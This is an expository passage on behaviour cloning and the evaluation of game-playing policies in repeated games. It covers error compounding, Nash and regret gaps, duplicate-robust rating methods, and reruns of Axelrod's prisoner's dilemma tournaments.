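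Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, meaning that they carry no information about what was true beforehand. Only the opponent's replies then count as evidence. The clone's opening defection therefore leaves the chance of facing tit-for-tat at three quarters, and the opponent's move in round 2 reveals which strategy it is playing. The clone draws a new guess about its opponent each round until it knows which one it faces, and it averages about 697 points.

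This correction requires a model of how the hidden fact affects the demonstrator's moves, which may be impossible to learn from unlabeled recordings. The correction matters less when the clone can infer the hidden fact from what it observes. The argument applies to any model that predicts the next step in a sequence, including a language model fine-tuned on recorded matches.

### How small errors compound

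A clone that has learned the right rule may still make occasional mistakes, which can lead to situations the demonstrator never reached. Suppose a clone of tit-for-tat makes one wrong move in every 1,000. If its opponent plays grim trigger, the first mistaken defection ends cooperation for the rest of the match. This happens in about 18 per cent of 200-round matches, and the clone loses an average of about 37 of its 600 points across all matches. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting after the mistake, and the average loss is just under 10 points. Against always cooperate, a mistaken defection gains the clone 2 points.

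Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. Let ε be the clone's error rate in the situations that the demonstrator's own play produces, let H be the number of rounds, and let each round cost at most 1 unit. Apart from a constant factor, the clone's expected extra cost is at most

ε × H²

One factor of H counts the rounds in which a mistake can happen, and the other counts the rounds that a mistake can affect. With H = 200 and ε = 0.001, the bound on the extra loss is 200² × 0.001 = 40 units. If a mistake affected only the round in which it occurred, the extra loss would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 units.

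The bound describes the worst case. The clone facing grim trigger loses only about 7 units, where 1 unit is 5 points. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the growth with H² can't be improved if we know only the error rate, even in problems with just three states.

Foster and colleagues show that after training on n recorded matches, the loss is at most H log|Π| / n, up to constant factors, where |Π| is the number of policies the clone could have learned. This bound grows with H rather than H². It applies when the demonstrator's moves are not random, those policies include the demonstrator's own, the clone uses the same rule in every round, and training maximises the log-probability of the recorded moves.

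The improvement comes from checking candidate rules against whole matches. A rule that errs once in 1,000 rounds will contradict about 18 per cent of recorded 200-round matches, so after 30 matches it has about one chance in 400 of still fitting the data.

There are 32 rules that choose a definite move for the opening and for each of the four outcomes of the previous round. With 1,000 matches of 200 rounds, Foster and colleagues' formula gives about 0.7 units. If the clone had to learn a separate rule for every round, the corresponding formula, which grows with the square of the number of rounds per match, would give about 111 units.

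Foster and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, clones trained on a given number of demonstrations did no worse relative to the expert when the task was longer. But they also prove that growth with H² is unavoidable in general for demonstrators that randomise, as generous tit-for-tat does when it forgives.

### Asking the demonstrator

If a clone's mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations, one remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, which does this, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes it, the clone and the demonstrator share control during practice. The demonstrator then gives the move it would have made in each situation that arose. The method adds these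 situations and moves to all the earlier data, retrains the clone and repeats. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

How much DAgger helps depends on how many points a single mistake loses when the demonstrator plays on afterwards. If that loss is at most μ, Foster and colleagues give a bound of μH log|Π| / n for a demonstrator whose moves are not random. Against a forgiving opponent, μ is a small constant, so the bound grows in proportion to H. Against grim trigger, an early mistake loses about two thirds of the points in the match, so μ grows with H and the bound again grows with H². The demonstrator can label the rounds after a mistaken defection, but following those labels cannot restore cooperation.

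All these bounds limit the harm from a clone's own errors when the rest of the game, including the opponent, stays the same, so they don't cover a new opponent. The clone that always cooperates has an error rate of zero among tit-for-tat players. The bound on the points it loses there is therefore zero, which is correct because it earns the full 600 points. But against an opponent that always defects, it scores 199 points less than tit-for-tat does.

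DAgger would not fix this clone if it practised only against tit-for-tat. Neither player would ever defect, so the demonstrator would label every situation "cooperate". If the clone also practised against an opponent that always defects, the demonstrator would label round 2 "defect", giving the clone its first example of retaliation.

### The value gap and the Nash gap

Researchers distinguish two quantities to measure what happens when the opponent changes its behaviour. The value gap is how much less a player earns when everyone follows the cloned policies than when everyone follows the demonstrators' policies. The Nash gap is the most that any one player could gain by switching away from its cloned policy while the others keep theirs. It is zero when the policies form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

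When a match continues with probability 0.99 after each round, two tit-for-tat demonstrators earn an average of 300 points each. Two clones that always cooperate earn the same, so the value gap is zero. No strategy can average more than 300 against tit-for-tat, but always defecting averages 500 against a clone. The Nash gap is therefore zero for the demonstrators and 200 for the clones.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proved that this problem can arise even with unlimited data. The paper studies a mediator that recommends moves to a group, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. A driver's regret is what they could gain by ignoring the recommendations while everyone else follows them. The regret gap compares the largest such gain under the cloned mediator with the largest under the original.

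Tang and colleagues constructed a game in which the clone matches the original mediator perfectly in every situation that obedient players reach, yet the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the game. If one player deviates, the game reaches a situation missing from the data, where the original mediator would have responded well but the clone may not. The value gap for cloning still has the usual bound of ε × H². The result shows that a small value gap doesn't guarantee a small regret gap, but it doesn't establish how often clones fail in ordinary games.

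The Nash gap also differs from the baseline gap. When a player switches to always defect against the cooperating clone, it gains 200 points, but the clone loses 300. These two amounts must be equal only in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. A clone can also have a Nash gap of zero while scoring far below tit-for-tat. Two players that always defect are in equilibrium, but over 200 rounds against tit-for-tat, a perfect clone of either would earn 204 points, while another tit-for-tat player would earn 600.

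### When the recordings cover enough

Cloning can keep the regret gap small if the recordings contain every situation a deviation could lead to. Tang and colleagues assume that each situation makes up at least a share β of the demonstrators' play, and that one deviation can lower the demonstrators' payoff by at most u. The clone's regret gap is then at most of the order of εuH/β. Rare situations weaken the guarantee because a clone can be quite wrong in them without raising its average error much.

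Mistakes in the recordings can improve coverage. If two tit-for-tat players each make a wrong move once in 100 rounds, then over a very long match each of the four possible outcomes of a round occurs about a quarter of the time, so the recordings show how tit-for-tat responds to each one. Coverage is much harder for demonstrators with longer memories. Ten rounds have more than a million possible histories, so β can't exceed about one in a million.

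Freihaut and colleagues obtain a weaker condition for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The demonstrators must be in a Nash equilibrium. The recordings need to cover only the situations that arise when one player plays a best response to the clone and the other still plays as the demonstrator did. Their coverage coefficient C compares how often each situation arises in that kind of play with how often it arises in the recordings. It is infinite if such play leads somewhere that the demonstrators never went. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash gap is at most

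C × 8/(1 − γ)² × √(|S| |A| log²(2|S|/δ) / N)

where γ is the discount factor, |S| is the number of situations, |A| is the number of moves and N is the number of recorded matches.

Rock-paper-scissors satisfies the condition easily. If the demonstrators play at random and the clone remembers one round, C is at most 6. With a memory of ten rounds, the limit rises to 118,098. But the bound is very loose even with a memory of one round. If a win is worth 1 point and γ = 0.99, the bound requires about 250 trillion matches to guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that the gap is at most 1 point. The formula is more useful for deciding what recordings must contain than for estimating how many to collect. A perfect clone of these demonstrators would score zero on average against every opponent, so it would be safe but unable to exploit any weakness.

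Freihaut and colleagues also show that some such condition is necessary. For any method that learns only from fixed recordings, there is a game with infinite C in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), even if the learner knows all the rules of the game. This is again a worst case. In a particular game with infinite C, the gap can still be small if the clone happens to guess the missing moves correctly.

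They also propose two methods that query the demonstrators. The first finds a best response to the current clone and asks what the demonstrator would do in the resulting situations. The second needs no best response and trains an opponent to steer play towards situations where the clone and the demonstrator differ most. In a small test game, the second method reduced the Nash gap where the recordings lacked coverage and plain cloning failed. Where coverage was good, cloning could do better with less data. According to the bounds, halving the gap takes 4 times as many recordings with cloning, 16 times as many queries with the first method, and 256 times as many with the second.

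*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) extends the analysis to games with any number of players, including those where players can gain together. It uses the Nash gap that *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced for games with very large populations. If the demonstrators are in equilibrium and their play reaches every situation, a clone that matches how often they make each move in each situation has a Nash gap of zero. Matching only how often each situation arises is not enough, because different moves can lead to the same situations but earn very different rewards.

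Real clones match their demonstrators only approximately. Bergerault and colleagues show that working out the smallest Nash gap a clone could have, given only the size of the matching error, is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. No one knows an efficient general method for finding one.

When each demonstrator plays a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, the Nash gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)² for n players and an average cloning error of ε. For two players, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40 on a scale where the largest possible gap is 200. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no strategy is dominant when players care enough about later rounds. Always defecting is best against an unconditional cooperator but does badly against tit-for-tat.

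For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term that depends on how far a player's best response can change when the others' policies change slightly. That term takes its largest possible value between tit-for-tat players. Replacing one of them with a clone that always cooperates produces no errors in the recorded situations, yet it changes the other player's best response from always cooperating to always defecting. The resulting limit exceeds the largest possible Nash gap, so it provides no guarantee.

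### Clones of human players

In *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior* (2020), Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi assembled 168,386 decisions from published experiments in which people played for real money. They kept the 8,257 sequences with complete histories, trained several learning programs on 8,000 of them and tested on the other 257. They cloned the players by rewarding the programs for each move that matched the human one, rather than by the standard method of maximising the probability of the recorded moves.

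Lin and colleagues measured prediction error and cooperation rates. People's cooperation rate fell from about 70 per cent to about 40 per cent over the course of a match. Simple bandit algorithms, which estimate each move's payoff and ignore the history of the match, came closest to this pattern. Q-learning and similar methods learned to defect almost all the time. Two other programs had fairly low prediction errors even though they had learned nothing and cooperated at random half the time, a rate close to the human average.

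The bandits' success leads Lin and colleagues to suggest that people may ignore the situation when they play. The evidence for this is weak, because very different behaviour can produce the same average rate of cooperation. If 55 per cent of players always cooperated and the rest always defected, the average would be the same as if every player cooperated at random 55 per cent of the time. Players who retaliate could also produce that average.

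The study also ran a tournament that included tit-for-tat, always cooperate and always defect. The clones of human play did not take part, and the learning programs that did learned to earn points, so the study gives no baseline gap for the clones. A cooperation rate alone would not be enough to calculate that gap, though it may help a designer who wants human-like partners for training another agent.

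A clone's cooperation rate is a poor predictor of its score. Suppose a clone ignores its opponent and cooperates at random in 55 per cent of rounds, roughly the middle of the human range. It would average about 2.35 points a round against tit-for-tat and 0.45 against always defect. Against the same opponents, tit-for-tat would average 3 and almost 1.

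## How a catalogue of strategies tests a policy

Prediction errors and cooperation rates are poor guides to how many points a policy will get, so the direct way to evaluate it is to have it play many different opponents and record its score. A catalogue, a large published collection of runnable strategies, provides those opponents. Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has more than 200 strategies. OpenSpiel, a library of games, includes the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs that Lanctot and colleagues used.

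### From matches to a table of scores

The tester first freezes the policy so that the test matches can't change it. The policy may still remember earlier rounds of the current match, but that memory must be empty when each match starts. Knight and colleagues found that Champion, which came second in Axelrod's second tournament, never reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over into the next match. With the bug fixed, Champion came twelfth in their rerun, although they couldn't tell whether the bug had affected the original result.

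The frozen policy plays every strategy in the catalogue many times. Its mean score against each one goes into a table, with a row for the policy and a column for each opponent. The catalogue mean is the weighted average of that row, using a stated weight for each opponent. The baseline plays the same opponents under the same rules, and subtracting its row from the policy's row shows which opponents the policy scores worse against than the baseline does.

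Four strategies, in matches of 200 rounds, are enough to show how a catalogue tests a policy. The cooperating clone learned only from pairs of tit-for-tat players and always cooperates. The probing policy defects in round 1 to test its opponent, then either keeps defecting or tries to restore cooperation.

| | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Always defect | Catalogue mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
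| Tit-for-tat | 600 | 600 | 600 | 199 | 499.75 |
| Cooperating clone | 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 450 |
| Probing policy | 998 | 599 | 202 | 198 | 499.25 |
| Clone minus tit-for-tat | 0 | 0 | 0 | −199 | −49.75 |
| Probing policy minus tit-for-tat | +398 | −1 | −398 | −1 | −0.5 |

Both learned policies score below tit-for-tat, for different reasons. The clone's entire shortfall comes from its games against always defect, so it lacks retaliation. The probing policy's mean is only slightly below tit-for-tat's, but only because it gains 398 points against one opponent and loses 398 against another.

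The table can also be reused, because each match involves only two strategies. Knight and colleagues ran one tournament of 272 strategies, then used its scores to calculate what would have happened if Axelrod had received one to four extra entries. This gave them results for nearly 79 million tournaments without any new matches. Tit-for-tat won between 61 and 85 per cent of them, depending on the number of extra entries.

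### How copies change the ranking

With equal weights, a strategy that appears twice in the catalogue counts twice. The next table adds a copy of one opponent to the four above and gives the new means.

| Extra copy | Tit-for-tat | Cooperating clone | Probing policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 499.75 | 450 | 499.25 |
| Always cooperate | 519.8 | 480 | 599 |
| Tit-for-tat | 519.8 | 480 | 519.2 |
| Grim trigger | 519.8 | 480 | 439.8 |
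| Always defect | 439.6 | 360 | 439 |

The probing policy scores 79 points more than tit-for-tat if the pool has a second copy of always cooperate, but 80 points less, and less than the clone, if the second copy is of grim trigger instead. The ranking still depends almost entirely on which of these two strategies is more common, as it did when the pool contained only them.

In a real catalogue, duplicates are harder to spot because they have different names and different code. Whether two opponents are duplicates can also depend on who is playing them. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger are the same opponent for the clone, which scores 600 points against each, but they are three different opponents for the probing policy.

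Some evidence suggests that catalogues contain a lot of repetition. Axelrod found that scores against five of the 63 entries in his second tournament predicted overall scores with an R² of 0.979, where 1 is a perfect fit. Knight and colleagues got 0.957 with the same five. Choosing the five after seeing the results would inflate the fit, but the high R² still suggests that many of the other opponents added little.

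Copies also affect which policies people build. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who kept adding whichever new model would top a ranking based on average performance. The models specialised in the skills that the test questions over-represented, because improving on the most common kind of question raises an average fastest. Similarly, a designer who tunes a policy for its mean score against a catalogue full of unconditional cooperators would end up with a policy that defects.

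### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a way to choose the weights that is meant to make copies irrelevant. Nash averaging treats the table of scores as a game between two imaginary players. One picks a policy and wants a high score, while the other picks an opponent and wants that score to be low. Either may choose at random. If S is the table of scores, p the probabilities of choosing each policy and q the probabilities of choosing each opponent, the two players settle on the solution of

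max over p, min over q, of pᵀSq

A policy's rating is its average score, weighted by the equilibrium q. When several equilibria exist, the method uses the one with maximum entropy, which spreads probability most evenly.

Their example with three agents that beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, shows the effect. All three start with equal ratings under Elo, the system that chess uses to predict results from rating differences. Adding a second copy of one agent lowers the Elo rating of the agent it beats by 63 points and raises the rating of the agent it loses to by 63. Nash averaging instead divides the copied agent's one-third weight into two sixths, and all the agents stay level. (Research on ratings calls such copies "clones", but they have nothing to do with behaviour cloning.)

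Nash averaging puts all the weight on always defect when applied to the small catalogue. That opponent holds each of the three policies to its lowest score, so the second player always picks it. The ratings are 199 for tit-for-tat, 198 for the probing policy and 0 for the clone. Adding copies of any opponent does not change these ratings, but they no longer reflect the probing policy's 398-point loss against grim trigger. Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash "a harsh master" and note that it takes control of the weights away from the user.

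The result also depends on the units. "Re-evaluating Evaluation" applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, whose scores use very different scales, so it rescaled each game to make the lowest score 0 and the highest 1. The same rescaling here reverses the weights. Always cooperate gets half, tit-for-tat and grim trigger get a quarter each, and always defect gets zero. All three policies then tie at 0.5, although the clone still earns no points against always defect. Rescaling also makes the probing policy's one-point loss against tit-for-tat count as much as its 398-point loss against grim trigger.

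*Nash without Numbers* (2026) avoids the problem of units by replacing scores with grades. On each Atari game, an agent gets one of four grades according to which quarter of the agents it falls in. But grades don't show the size of a difference, which a designer often wants to know when a policy has lost to a baseline.

### Later methods

Nash averaging applies to two players with opposed interests. Using it for the prisoner's dilemma means assuming that every opponent is trying to lower the policy's score, and most strategies in a catalogue aren't. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players with any payoffs. It uses a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over all players' joint choices where no player would gain on average by committing to one strategy instead. A strategy's rating is the average change in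 payoff from switching to it, so no rating is above zero. To choose among equilibria, the method makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes that rating, and repeats the step for the remaining strategies. The paper proves that the ratings always exist, are unique and don't change when someone adds an exact copy of a strategy.

The maximum-entropy rule can lead to a different equilibrium when someone adds a copy of an existing strategy. With two options, A and B, the most even choice gives each a half. With a second copy of B, it gives each entry a third, so the two copies of B together get two thirds. To address this, Liu and colleagues replaced ordinary entropy with a version that accounts for similarity between strategies and treats a group of copies as one.

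These methods are now used to rank language models. *Game Arena* (2026) ranks models at Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles, using an equilibrium instead of average win rates. The equilibrium is for an imaginary game in which two players choose models and a third chooses the role that the models will play.

Most catalogues contain near-copies rather than exact ones, such as a strategy that cooperates in every round except the last alongside one that always cooperates. Berriaud and Wattenhofer write in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) that earlier methods offer no guarantee once a copy differs even slightly from the original. They instead measure the distance between entries and make close neighbours share weight. Their construction covered only ordinary geometric spaces. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extended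 the approach to any measure of distance. Its main example is social media posts, and it lists the evaluation of models on benchmarks as another use.

The 2026 method links all entries within some distance r of each other and groups those with exactly the same links. In its simplest form, it gives every group equal weight and divides that weight equally among the group's members. The method then averages the weights over a range of values of r, so that what counts as a copy doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

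Suppose we add a fifth opponent to the catalogue, a strategy that defects only in the last round. We measure the distance between two opponents by the largest difference in what any of the three policies scores against them. The new strategy is 4 points from always cooperate, and every other pair is at least 395 points apart. If opponents within a cutoff distance share the weight of one opponent, and we average the weights over all cutoffs from 0 to 300 points, always cooperate and the new strategy get about 12.6 per cent each and the other three opponents about 24.9 per cent each. The probing policy then leads tit-for-tat by less than half a point, compared with 79 points if all five opponents had equal weight.

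Berriaud and colleagues prove that the total weight of a cluster of near-copies has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of copies. Someone still has to choose how to measure the distance between opponents. If the measure used only the clone's scores against them, the method would treat always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger as one opponent.

### When copies should count

Ignoring copies isn't always right. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that a method that ignores copied tasks can't give some tasks more weight than others, and may end up judging agents on just a few tasks despite plenty of data. The paper treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents. In the small catalogue, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defect would rank tit-for-tat above the probing policy, and always cooperate would rank them the other way. Reversing the result would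 take three more copies of always cooperate, rather than one. But because only the rankings count, a one-point difference carries as much weight as a difference of 398.

Under some voting rules, adding copies of the candidates won't change the winner, as long as the results are complete. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested methods that rank agents while results are still arriving. Adding eight near-identical copies to a field of eight generally increased the errors in ranking the original agents.

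The weight given to each opponent should depend on what the catalogue is for. If it represents a population that the policy will meet, and half of that population always cooperates, then those opponents should have half the weight. If always cooperate appears often only because several programmers submitted similar code, its frequency doesn't show how often the policy will meet it. Publishing the score against each opponent lets readers apply their own weights.

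A tester can also check whether the choice of opponents affects the scores. *SocialGym* (2026), which ranks language models on social games, recalculated each model's rating against the top three, middle four and bottom three models separately. The ratings depended little on which opponents a model had faced. Scores against a catalogue that mixes unconditional cooperators with grim triggers are much more likely to depend on the choice of opponents.

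### Measures of the worst case

A policy can have a good mean score and still do disastrously against one opponent, so testers also measure its worst results. The simplest measure is the policy's lowest score against any member of the catalogue. A lower quantile is less sensitive to a single opponent. The tenth percentile, for example, is the score that the policy exceeds against 90 per cent of the catalogue.

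Exploitability measures how much the most damaging opponent gains against a policy. Lanctot and colleagues define it for rock-paper-scissors as the score of a best response to the policy. Finding an exact best response usually takes too much computation, so they approximate it in two ways. The first, within-population exploitability, is the highest average score that any catalogue member achieves against the policy. The second trains new opponents to beat the policy. For each of the 43 programs, they trained eight opponents, using two learning methods with four memory lengths each, and kept the best result.

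In rock-paper-scissors, the policy loses whatever the opponent gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can earn 600 points against tit-for-tat by cooperating, which doesn't harm tit-for-tat. The largest margin by which any opponent outscores the policy is therefore a better measure of exploitation in that game than the opponent's score.

| | Tit-for-tat | Cooperating clone | Probing policy |
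|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 199 | 0 | 198 |
| Lowest gap to tit-for-tat | 0 | −199 | −398 |
| Largest deficit to a catalogue member | 5 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Score of a best response to the policy | 602 | 1,000 | 602 |

Only the gap reveals the probing policy's weakness, which is that it loses points when its own attempts to exploit an opponent fail. The other measures detect losses from being exploited. The policy's largest deficit is small because grim trigger also scores badly once cooperation ends. A newly trained opponent that maximised its own points would learn to defect in the first two rounds and then cooperate until the last round, which would still leave the probing policy with 592 points.

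The approximations have other limits:

- A quantile ignores everything below it. In a catalogue of 272 strategies, a policy could score zero against 27 of them without affecting its tenth percentile. Copies shift quantiles just as they shift the mean.
- Within-population exploitability can find a weakness only if some catalogue member happens to exploit it. On average, it reached about three quarters of the value that the trained opponents achieved. It can also be too high, because the largest of many noisy averages tends to be a lucky one. Uniform random play got a positive value although no opponent can beat it in the long run.
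- A trained opponent is only as good as its training. If it fails to beat the policy, a better learner might still succeed.

Lanctot and colleagues also combine two measures into one by subtracting within-population exploitability from the average score. They weight both equally but note that other uses may need different weights.

### Settings that change the result

Match length can decide the ranking. In the four-opponent catalogue, always defect averages 2n + 2 points over n rounds and tit-for-tat averages 2.5n − 0.25, so always defect is ahead in matches of up to four rounds and behind in longer ones. In his second tournament, Axelrod kept the match lengths secret so that players could not plan a last-round defection, and he used the same five lengths for every pair. Four were 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds, and Knight and colleagues inferred from the reported average that the fifth was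 156.

Noise can also change the ranking. Suppose every move has a 1 per cent chance of flipping. A flipped move will then usually end tit-for-tat's cooperation with grim trigger, after about 50 rounds on average, and tit-for-tat's score in that match falls from 600 to about 300. The probing policy still scores about 200 against grim trigger, because it loses that cooperation even without noise. Its gain against always cooperate hardly changes. Averaged over the four opponents, the probing policy goes from half a point behind tit-for-tat to roughly 70 points ahead.

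Testers also have to decide whether each policy plays a copy of itself, as every entry did in Axelrod's tournament. When two probing policies meet, both defect in round 1 and cooperate in round 2. Each then classifies the other as an unconditional cooperator and defects for the rest of the match, so each earns 202 points. Including that match lowers the probing policy's mean to 439.8, as would adding a second grim trigger to the catalogue. A baseline gap should leave out self-matches, because they give each policy a different opponent. Knight and colleagues ran Axelrod's tournament with and without self-matches, and tit-for-tat won either way.

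Matches against random strategies need to be repeated because their scores vary by chance. Always defect scores 5 or 1 with equal probability in each round against uniform random play. Its total over 200 rounds averages 600, with a standard deviation of about 28. Averaging over 100 matches reduces the standard deviation to 2.8 points, which is still more than the half-point gap between tit-for-tat and the probing policy. When Knight and colleagues repeated Axelrod's tournament 25,000 times, tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs and another entry, by Otto Borufsen, won about 31 per cent. Axelrod ran it only once, so a different set of random numbers could well have produced a different winner.

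Varying the tournament settings at random avoids relying on a single choice. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* drew random fields of 3 to 195 strategies and ran tournaments with and without noise, and with fixed and random endings. Each strategy took part in about 5,154 tournaments of each type, which gives a spread of results instead of one rank.

### Opponents the policy has already met

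A policy's mean score across a catalogue is hard to interpret if the policy trained on some of the strategies in it. The probing policy trained on always cooperate and tit-for-tat, which make up half of the small catalogue. Against these two, it averages 198.5 points more than tit-for-tat does. Against grim trigger and always defect, which it did not train on, it averages 199.5 points fewer. The overall gap of −0.5 is the average of these two differences, so it would change if the catalogue contained more strategies of either kind.

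Scores against training opponents are useful if the policy will face those same opponents. To measure how well it plays against unfamiliar ones, a tester has to keep some strategies out of training and report the scores against them separately. The difference can be large. One of Lanctot and colleagues' learners averaged about 220 points a match against programs it had trained on, and 120 to 130 against programs kept out of training.

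Overlap can also arise without further training. If a designer saves several versions of a policy and keeps the one with the highest catalogue mean, that mean will tend to be too high because the designer used it to choose the policy. The tester needs another set of opponents to measure the chosen policy fairly.

A held-out test can be easier than it looks if a held-out strategy closely resembles one used in training. Spiteful tit-for-tat, one of the strategies that Harper and colleagues used, plays tit-for-tat until its opponent defects twice in a row, then defects for the rest of the match. The probing policy defects only once before it returns to cooperation, so it would earn the same 599 points against this strategy as against tit-for-tat. Holding out spiteful tit-for-tat would therefore test the probing policy against behaviour it had already met in training.

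## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments with hundreds of strategies

Ranking strategies against a large field goes back to two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod reported in 1980. Fourteen programs entered the first, and each played all the others, a copy of itself and a player that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, scored highest. After publishing the results, Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 strategies, and tit-for-tat won again. He concluded from its success that a strategy should never defect first, should retaliate against defection, should return to cooperating afterwards, should not try to outscore its opponent, and should be simple.

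The first of those wins is hard to check. Nobody kept the code, so the maintainers of the Axelrod-Python library rebuilt the programs from Axelrod's descriptions, as the blog Un peu de math recounts. Some descriptions left a lot open. For one anonymous entry, the maintainers had little to go on except that its probability of cooperating often ended up between 30 and 70 per cent, so their version draws a probability from that range. According to the Axelrod documentation's *Running Axelrod’s First Tournament*, the results of the rebuilt tournament change with the random numbers, and tit-for-tat wins only some of the runs. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from the original tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the measure of success and the exact payoffs. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.)

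The evidence from the second tournament is more reliable because its programs survive. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns by Knight and colleagues, but its average lead was tiny. It scored 2.878 points a round against 2.861 for Otto Borufsen's program, a difference of less than 3 points in a match of average length.

### A field that suited tit-for-tat

Strategies in the rerun cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves. Only those in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. The entrants already knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. In a field like this, a strategy that never defects first earns 3 points a round from most of its opponents, and a more cunning strategy has few opponents it can exploit.

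Axelrod's formula for predicting a program's average score from five of its opponents gives another view of the same field:

score = 0.795 + 0.202a + 0.198b + 0.110c + 0.072d + 0.086e

The letters stand for a program's points per round against S₆, Reversed State Transition, Ruler, Tester and Tranquilizer. A program that earned 3 points a round against each of the five would have a predicted average of about 2.80, close to the top of the table. Knight and colleagues found that adding more predictors improved the fit very little. A learner trained only against these five might therefore have done well in 1980, but the formula describes only that field and can't predict how the same learner would do in another.

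Knight and colleagues recalculated the tournaments after adding every combination of one to four strategies from a pool of 209 later ones. This showed how much the results depended on which strategies entered.

| Newcomers | Tournaments | Tit-for-tat won | Borufsen's program won | A newcomer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | about 1.5 million | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
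| 4 | about 77 million | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

Other programs from the original field won the rest. The jump from 61 to 75 per cent in the last row is odd, since averages over every possible combination would normally change smoothly. Knight and colleagues don't explain it.

As the first row shows, none of the 209 newcomers won when each joined Axelrod's field on its own, even though they included the trained policies that lead much larger tournaments. Each finished behind at least one fixed program written by 1980. This may be partly because the opponents were unfamiliar and partly because so few of them were exploitable, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

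A batch of strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament displaced tit-for-tat from first place. The batch included a few zero-determinant strategies, which enforce a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores. These were spread across the ranking, but a generous one won with 2.834 points a round. Borufsen's program came second, generous tit-for-tat third and tit-for-tat fourth, with 2.812. The players still cooperated 73 per cent of the time.

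In *A new preprint*, a blog post about the reproduction, Knight writes that tit-for-tat's many wins reflect how well the field in Axelrod's tournament suited it and do not show that it was strong. He says that generalising from that tournament "is a mistake".

### The tournament with 272 strategies

The later strategies came from Axelrod-Python, a library that Knight started in 2015 and dozens of volunteers have since extended. The Axelrod documentation classifies each strategy by whether it uses chance, how many past rounds it takes into account and whether it uses information such as the match length. Organisers can therefore exclude strategies that use the match length to identify the last round. Automated tests cover all of the library's code, which is useful in a field where researchers have often had to rebuild each other's strategies from short written descriptions.

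In their full tournament, Knight and colleagues combined the 63 original strategies with the 209 new ones. The cooperation rate fell to about 63 per cent. A trained lookup table came first with 2.802 points a round, and 11 of the top 16 strategies were trained. Borufsen's program, the best entry from Axelrod's tournament, came 16th with 2.735. Tit-for-tat therefore finished 17th or lower, at least 0.067 points a round behind the winner, which is about 10 points over a match of average length.

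Borufsen's program usually behaves like tit-for-tat, but it can escape from alternating or mutual defection. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often its opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the opponent looks random or mostly hostile. These additions gave it no advantage over tit-for-tat among Axelrod's mostly friendly entrants, but in the larger field they put it ahead of every other program from 1980.

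Omega tit-for-tat, a designed strategy that breaks out of cycles of retaliation, came third and outscored nine of the eleven trained policies. Gradual, a fixed rule that answers each new defection with a longer punishment and then cooperates twice to make peace, came ninth and outscored four of them.

### How to train a tournament winner

Harper and colleagues produced these trained policies by taking several general-purpose designs and searching for good settings for each.

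A lookup table gives a move for every combination of a few remembered moves. The most successful one uses the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two and the player's own last two. Each of these six moves has two possibilities, so the table has 2⁶ = 64 entries. A variant stores a probability of cooperating in each entry, but after training, 52 of the 64 probabilities were exactly 0 or 1.

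A finite state machine is in one of a fixed number of states, 16 in the largest version. Its state and the opponent's last move determine both its next move and its next state. A state can indicate, for example, that the opponent has been testing the machine, so earlier events can affect its moves even though it doesn't store their details. Hidden Markov models work similarly but choose their moves and states by chance.

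The neural networks were small, with a single hidden layer that had just five nodes in one version. Their inputs were the opponent's first two moves, both players' last two moves, running totals of cooperation and defection, and the round number.

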